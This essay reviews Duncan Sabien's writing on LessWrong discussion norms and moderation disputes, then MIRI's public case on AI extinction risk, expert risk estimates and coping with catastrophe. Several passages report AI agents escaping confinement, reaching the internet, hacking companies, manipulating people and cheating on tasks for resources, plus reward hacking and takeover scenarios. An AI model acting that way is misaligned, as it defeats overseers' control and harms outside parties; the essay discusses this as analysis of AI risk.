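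Davis agrees that goodwill makes for pleasant conversation, but asks how a rougher style would lead people to wrong answers more often. He also warns that people who treat one another as collaborators may let through errors that an opponent would have caught. He was mainly criticizing Bensinger's "goodwill", but the point applies equally to Sabien's fifth guideline. Another reader wondered why that guideline included the word "converge", since people who each aim at the truth should end up agreeing anyway.

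One reviewer defended the lists by extending the comparison. The reviewer argued that rules for finding the truth can differ from rules for friendly chat, just as a book on motors for physicists would reasonably differ from one for boat builders. The reviewer still accepted Davis's criticism of "goodwill".

Davis is right that neither list separates the rules that follow from the logic of evidence, such as considering alternatives, from those that keep people willing to talk. *Killing Socrates* defends the manners Davis questions. Rudeness doesn't make an argument invalid, but it may drive away people who would have contributed more arguments. Whether that loss outweighs the errors that go unchallenged when people are polite is an empirical question, and so far both sides have answered it with anecdotes.

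### Blocking critics

LessWrong lets established authors block users from commenting on their posts. Besides Davis, Sabien blocked Said Achmiz, a prolific critic who had built an online edition of Yudkowsky's early essays and an alternative interface for LessWrong. When a user proposed Sabien's list as the site's standard, Achmiz objected that a site should not adopt norms that some of its members could not discuss. *Killing Socrates* made the problem worse. Sabien didn't name Achmiz in it, but commenters did, and Achmiz could not reply there.

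Raymond Arnold, a moderator, defended blocking in general, arguing that authors write more when they can keep out people they find unbearable and that a blocked critic can still post elsewhere. But he thought that posts pushing for site-wide norms should stay open to everyone, which concedes the most important part of Achmiz's objection. An author who wants everyone to follow a rule has a weaker claim to choose who may criticise it.

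The quarrel spread over several threads, and in April 2023 Arnold announced a preliminary verdict in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*. The moderators suspended both users, allowing each a couple of comments, until they agreed to change their behaviour or accept limits on it. Arnold thought both men followed the explicit rules but were trying to be good members of a kind of community that LessWrong did not want to become.

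Arnold cared about most of the norms Sabien cared about but thought his way of enforcing them had too many downsides. Sabien wanted someone to correct misrepresentations within about a day. Arnold answered that the moderators would not intervene in most cases, and advised users to downvote the comment, say once that it was false, and move on. Sabien expected that he could accept most versions of the proposed terms. He also predicted that many of the valued writers who had left would have been more likely to stay under stricter moderation, and suggested asking about ten of them. He would take it seriously if five out of eight disagreed. Arnold replied that the poll should separate stricter moderation in general from Sabien's particular concerns. This was a sensible correction, since a writer might want stricter moderation without caring much about those concerns.

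Part of the dispute was about requests for examples, which Achmiz had suggested Sabien wanted to discourage. In the comments on the verdict, Sabien called such requests a core cooperative move, but objected to people who spend 85% or more of their comments asking others to do work. The essayist Gwern thought LessWrong needed more requests for examples, and would have asked for three at a time. Sabien's distinction is reasonable, but readers can't apply it from a single thread, because the comment "Examples?" may be helpful from one person and part of a tiresome pattern from another.

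### The duty to answer

The moderators eventually limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. In August 2025, Oliver Habryka, the head administrator, banned him for three years after a new fight over another author's decision to block him. Habryka's argument for the ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* closely resembles the argument in *Killing Socrates*. He guesses that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing the comment, so a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author.

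The two men disagreed most sharply about what an author's silence means. Achmiz held that authors are always obliged to answer requests for examples or clarification, though someone else may answer for them, and that if nobody does, readers should take the author to be ignorant. Habryka replied that moderators and authors had rejected this view, but that few people ever saw them do so, and so authors still felt they had to answer. Achmiz had asked why the site didn't tell all its users that they need not reply, but Habryka thought an announcement would change little.

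An unanswered question is weak evidence against a post. An author with a good example would often give it, but busy authors ignore good questions too. Achmiz's rule also breaks Sabien's sixth guideline, because it attributes the author's silence to ignorance when other explanations also fit.

Habryka's method was further from Sabien's. He wrote that moderators must sometimes judge a comment's tone without being able to show how its words produce it. The seventh and tenth guidelines call for explicit reasoning in such cases. Habryka did spend dozens of hours on a public explanation, and he acknowledged that Achmiz might be oblivious, though he thought the ambiguity was more likely strategic. Achmiz replied that he understood the moderators' norms perfectly well and disagreed with them.

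The ban was still disputed in May 2026, when a defender of Achmiz wrote in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* that it contradicted the site's own values. The writer considered Achmiz the best person to consult when worried about fooling oneself: "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." A commenter on the ban announcement had taken the opposite view, that people can criticise clearly and honestly without being cruel, and that those who think otherwise lack the skill to do so. If so, LessWrong doesn't need Achmiz's manner, but it still needs someone to ask the questions he asked.

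## Public argument about AI risk and work for MIRI

Late in 2025, Sabien answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some were about money, and others were about why anyone should trust MIRI's judgement about AI. Sabien answered the questions about trust at length.

### MIRI's case and its campaign

MIRI argues in *The Problem* that AI will not stop at the human level. It cites the example of AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. MIRI expects AI to become superintelligent, meaning substantially better than humans at every mental task. It thinks such a system would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethally dangerous. It expects present methods to lead to human extinction, though it thinks a sufficiently aggressive response from governments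 could prevent this.

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, by Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, explained how MIRI would spread this message. MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI. People had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She refused because other organisations already offered a milder version, and because she thought a mild message would never produce such drastic laws. In the meantime, she asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls they would need to stop dangerous work quickly. MIRI would not build demonstrations of frightening AI, since by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst abilities it would be too late. She planned lasting material ("rock"), such as a website and a short book, to support interviews and social media posts ("wave").

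Duleba stepped back from managing the team in late 2024. According to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, then joined the team and took over some of her duties. The main project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI called its "major attempt" to warn policymakers and the public. According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, the book came out in September 2025 and reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list.

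Some people who worry about AI are less blunt. Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that one safety researcher had mentioned everyone's possible death as if it were a fun fact, and that another had obscured it with dry qualifications. Wennerberg thought that protesters with posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL" at least made the point clearly. The title of MIRI's book is just as clear. But Wennerberg found that few people outside the rationalist community and its neighbours take such warnings seriously, and the audience at a book talk laughed at a question about them. A clear warning can still sound absurd to people who have not heard the reasons for it, so MIRI also needed someone to argue with doubters.

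### Whether it matters how AI is built

One doubter on the forum, whom Sabien addressed as Yarrow, quoted Clara Collier's critical *Asterisk Magazine* review of the book. Yarrow wanted MIRI to explain why deep learning had not changed its views. Deep learning adjusts a huge number of values in a system until the system performs well on examples, whereas programmers wrote the rules of older "symbolic" AI by hand.

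Sabien answered that the choice between the two was never a crux for Yudkowsky. As Sabien understands him, Yudkowsky is concerned with what a system can do. An AI that could end all wars or invent a way to extend human life would also have to be good at things like persuasion, and it would be extremely hard to make safe. On this view, it is easier "by many orders of magnitude" to create such a system that doesn't care about human flourishing than one that does. Sabien thinks deep learning makes this worse, because developers now grow their systems instead of crafting them from parts they understand.

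He allows one exception, for a particular architecture that "might make reliable alignment possible at all". His opponents think deep learning may be that exception. Collier pointed out that the most capable systems learn from human text, which carries human values and ways of thinking. If this is right, developers start with an enormous record of people keeping promises, comforting one another and condemning cruelty, rather than picking at random from all possible minds, most of which would be indifferent to people. The result may be much closer to human values than one would guess from how few possible minds share them, because the text would steer training towards those values.

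Sabien called this objection "badly, badly wrong" but gave no reasons in his comment, instead referring readers to the book's online supplement. He also said that Collier had got basic facts about the book wrong but didn't name any, although his own guidelines tell people to quote what led them to such a conclusion. A good reply to the objection is that a system can know what people value without valuing it, just as a con artist understands trust. Human text also describes plenty of lying, and developers later train models by rewarding results, which may teach them habits that nobody intended. Training on human text therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will share human values, but it may still help a great deal, and only experiments can show how much. The way AI is built is therefore a crux for Collier, even if it isn't one for Yudkowsky.

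### Predicting the winner of a chess game

Sabien admits that Yudkowsky was wrong in some of his guesses about which kinds of AI would succeed. He thinks it would be "disingenuous" to conclude that Yudkowsky can't predict the future, and compares forecasting AI to watching Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Spectators will usually guess the mid-game position wrong, but they can be almost certain that Stockfish will win. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same contrast in the book. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the loss of control over superhuman AI as their "one easy call" about a technology whose future is otherwise hard to imagine.

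The comparison shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. But people are confident that Stockfish will win because chess programs have repeatedly beaten humans under fixed rules and with equal pieces. If Stockfish had only its king, it could not win however well it played, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Predicting whether a superintelligence would win therefore requires knowing what it would start with and what else it could get.

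Shahin Kaveh, a physicist, makes this objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). Kaveh accepts that machines could surpass the best humans but thinks the physical world would hold them back, because moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time and somebody would notice the preparations for a simultaneous attack everywhere. Kaveh mainly argues against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels.

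The objection is strongest against that date, but Sabien gives no date, and slow construction is little protection against a system that can wait, or that people supply with whatever it needs. He points out that the leading companies let their systems talk to anyone on Earth and, in many cases, write and run their own code with no oversight. In chess terms, such a system has far more than a king. Whether it could get enough to defeat everyone else depends on things like factories, laboratories and computer security, and we can't learn about those from chess.

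The chess comparison also does not excuse every mistake. According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That was a prediction about the final outcome. The reviewer fairly adds that a serial predictor of doom can still be right, but the error is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less and examine the arguments more closely. Sabien himself cites MIRI's record when it is good, saying that today's systems show the deception, hacking and "emergent drives" that MIRI expected, so he must also count its failed predictions.

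In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the closest thing to a standard case for catastrophe, and complain that the case is unfalsifiable. They have a stake in the matter, since critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world through their own work. The complaint would be fair against anyone who counted every correct guess as confirmation and dismissed every wrong one as a detail. But Sabien says his view depends on how powerful a system is and how precisely anyone can specify its goals, so a dependable way to set the goals of very powerful systems would count against him. However, MIRI could reply that what works on today's models may fail on a superintelligence, and its critics could not disprove this without building one.

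Sabien thinks people also misread some of MIRI's arguments as forecasts. Years ago, many assumed that any competent company would keep a superintelligence off the internet and let only a few trusted employees talk to it. MIRI answered that a sufficiently capable system could escape even then. Companies later connected their models to the internet from the start, and some readers concluded that MIRI had been wrong. Sabien is right to reject this conclusion, because arguing that a system could escape confinement doesn't predict that companies will confine it. His defence depends on the original wording, though, and it doesn't work for claims that specified a date.

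### The year after the book

On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Sabien and its two authors published a post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. They recall that it won praise from people as different as Steve Bannon, Whoopi Goldberg and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and that a congressman held it up in Congress. Sabien evidently kept writing with MIRI's leaders after his name disappeared from its staff page.

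The post then reviews the year. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had begun to finish software jobs that take people hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that the three writers considered as good at hacking as a nation state. In May, agents broke loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI disclosed part of the story at the end of July. The writers link to an August investigation by METR, a group that tests AI models, as evidence that things had been much worse than OpenAI first implied. They describe swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain resources, argued among themselves, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality.

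These events support MIRI's claim that capable systems will get out, and they count against the view that training on human text would be enough to make AI safe. The agents seem to have learned leadership, peer pressure and even self-sacrifice from people without learning to stay within the limits of their task. Someone who shares Collier's view could answer that this behaviour is very human, and not what one would expect from an alien mind. The swarms also ended one after another, so the summer shows that developers can lose control of their systems for a while, which is much less than the book claims will happen with superintelligence.

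MIRI still wants a worldwide halt. In its newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), it offered a sample treaty to show that one is possible, and said a halt was the only course its researchers had examined that did not carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. By the autumn, AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown, according to MIRI's *Meeting the moment*. MIRI mentioned the rogue agents and a resignation from Anthropic in the same sentence, so it is hard to tell how much the book contributed.

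### Divided experts and the burden of proof

Yarrow also doubted that Yudkowsky knew enough about modern AI to be worth hearing. Sabien replied that people who can judge the arguments should do so and ignore reputations. He said everyone else should look at the balance of expert opinion, because almost any claim has some supporter with credentials. He thinks AI experts are fairly split, and that many respected ones, including Geoffrey Hinton, take Yudkowsky seriously while disagreeing with much of what he says.

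He then argues that the disagreement among AI experts is itself alarming. Nuclear physicists understand reactors, so they don't make wildly different predictions about what will happen inside one. If AI experts can't agree on whether an invention will kill everyone, nobody understands it well enough.

Even the worried experts give estimates that are hard to compare. MIRI quotes two from Hinton, and Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. Another comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed him in November 2026 for *Paul Christiano*.

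| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, on what to tell governments | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Hinton, April 2024 | over 50% | "the existential threat", with no date |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | about 20% | AI misalignment makes normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or effects such as war |
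| Christiano, November 2026 | closer to 10% than 1% | AI takes over or disempowers humanity within a year |

These are not a fair sample of the field, since writers tend to quote people with striking numbers, but they do support Sabien's point that disagreement is a reason for caution. Suppose half of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other half at 1%. Someone who trusts both groups equally would put it at 25.5%, a risk no one would accept from a bridge or an aeroplane. That figure is also far below the certainty in the book's title. If nobody understands AI well, MIRI doesn't either, so its confidence is as doubtful as the optimists'.

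When a forum user accused him of a motte-and-bailey, Sabien replied that his comments did not conflict with the book, which he endorses. The comments and the book are compatible, but expert disagreement is evidence only for the modest claim that the risk is too high, not for the claim that everyone will die, which needs separate support.

His argument about the burden of proof depends only on the modest claim. He finds it "very, very weird" that critics must make an airtight case that a powerful new technology is dangerous, when its builders don't have to make one that it's a good idea. He says that even splitting the burden equally would be an improvement. This is his most persuasive argument, because people can accept it even if they think catastrophe is unlikely. Makers of new medicines already have to show that their products are safe before selling them.

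But no one can be expected to make an airtight case, and delay has downsides too. Duleba notes in the strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, given how much good they could do. Sabien would need to say how much evidence of safety is enough and who should judge it. The argument also applies to MIRI, which has to show that governments could enforce a worldwide halt without doing other serious harm.

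### Whether the optimists have a plan

Sabien says that the optimists "do not have an actual concrete plan" and that their answers are "handwaving and platitudes". AI companies do make some plans. Anthropic, for example, has used a scale of AI Safety Levels, which require stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. But such a scale mostly covers when a company should be careful, and Sabien is asking how anyone would align a superintelligence.

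Christiano's answer to that question partly supports Sabien's view. He expects developers can get through the next few generations of models by building better graders, which judge a model's work during training, and by fixing "reward hacks", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will solve that problem while they are rapidly improving themselves. The plan has concrete first steps, but its decisive stage depends on a solution nobody has invented.

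Several weak approaches could still be fairly strong together. If three of them each had a 40% chance of working, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But the failures are probably related. For instance, if all three rely on people being able to tell good work from bad, a system clever enough to fool those people would defeat them all.

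Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development does not slow down. Combined with his 10% risk of takeover, this suggests he sees about a 30% chance of a takeover that year if superintelligence arrives, or somewhat more, because the 10% allows for a slowdown and the one in three doesn't. So he agrees with Sabien that nobody has a reliable method, but still thinks humanity would probably get through that year without a takeover. He also asks for less than MIRI does. He wants companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from thieves.

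### Speaking for an employer

Sabien marked which of his comments were his own opinions and which drew on his position at MIRI. When donors asked which of its projects had worked, he praised the book and the team that studied the theory of agents (systems that pursue goals). He also volunteered that many people at MIRI had worked in 2020 and 2021 on an ambitious and speculative research idea that "resulted in (essentially) nothing", though he still considers it the right bet.

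Outsiders can't tell from a project's failure alone whether it was a good gamble. Sabien says MIRI's staff seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of success, which would mean that about a fifth of the projects they gave a 20% chance should have succeeded. He doesn't provide a list of past estimates and results. MIRI could publish one without giving up any of its freedom to try strange things, and donors would learn more from it than from his assurance.

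*MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* had a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, but Sabien told donors who want to buy a specific, known product that they should give MIRI less. He explained that MIRI tries many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, and does not want to justify every one exhaustively. When a reader suggested that MIRI kept work private for fear of speeding up dangerous research, Sabien said that this was not why it published no full list of outputs and spending.

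He was less accommodating about Yudkowsky's character, and rejected as false the claim that Yudkowsky's usual response to criticism is rage and humiliation. In January 2026, the critic who had quoted Collier added a correction to the fundraiser thread, admitting they had misremembered important details of old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger.

### Living with the prospect of catastrophe

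Sabien had written about the fear of extinction before he joined MIRI's communications team. *A Way To Be Okay* (Sabien, 2023) describes how he copes with believing that AI will probably destroy humanity. He wrote it alongside Duleba's *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), which is for anyone who fears an unprecedented disaster in their lifetime, whether from AI, climate change or a pandemic.

Sabien starts from the idea of fabricated options. People torment themselves over what they might have done, when often they were already at their limit and "giving more" was never possible. He adds that he used to advise middle school students not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A child who can be content only when a parent admits being unfair may wait forever, but can choose another goal.

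He then applies this to extinction. He finds fairly convincing a theory of psychology which holds that people feel all right only if they have a plan and expect it to succeed. A plan that requires surviving the next thirty years may fail whatever they do, so Sabien's plan is to do the best he can with what he has. He considered it overwhelmingly likely that nothing he tried would prevent disaster, but nobody could stop him from trying. He also insists that good years count even if they end badly. Girls in Afghanistan went to school for nearly two decades before the Taliban returned, and school made their lives better in those years.

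The weak point of this standard is the word "best", because people can't observe the limit of their own effort. An anxious person may never feel they have reached it, and a complacent one may think they have too soon. Sabien partly answers the first worry by saying that only a realistic best counts, since anything higher is another fabricated option. The standard also suits a person better than an institution. Sabien judges MIRI's failed research push in much the same way, as a sound decision with a bad outcome, but donors are paying for a chance to change the outcome.

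In the essay, Sabien describes what works for him and doesn't claim it will work for others. After Strohl challenged the essay in the comments, Sabien added a postscript saying that he was "actually just wrong here" and that people should be "Potential Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase adapts one from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, whose knight gives up the thing he most wants and goes on loving it. Sabien thought he had missed this because, when one of his goals proves impossible, he looks for another way to serve the value behind it.
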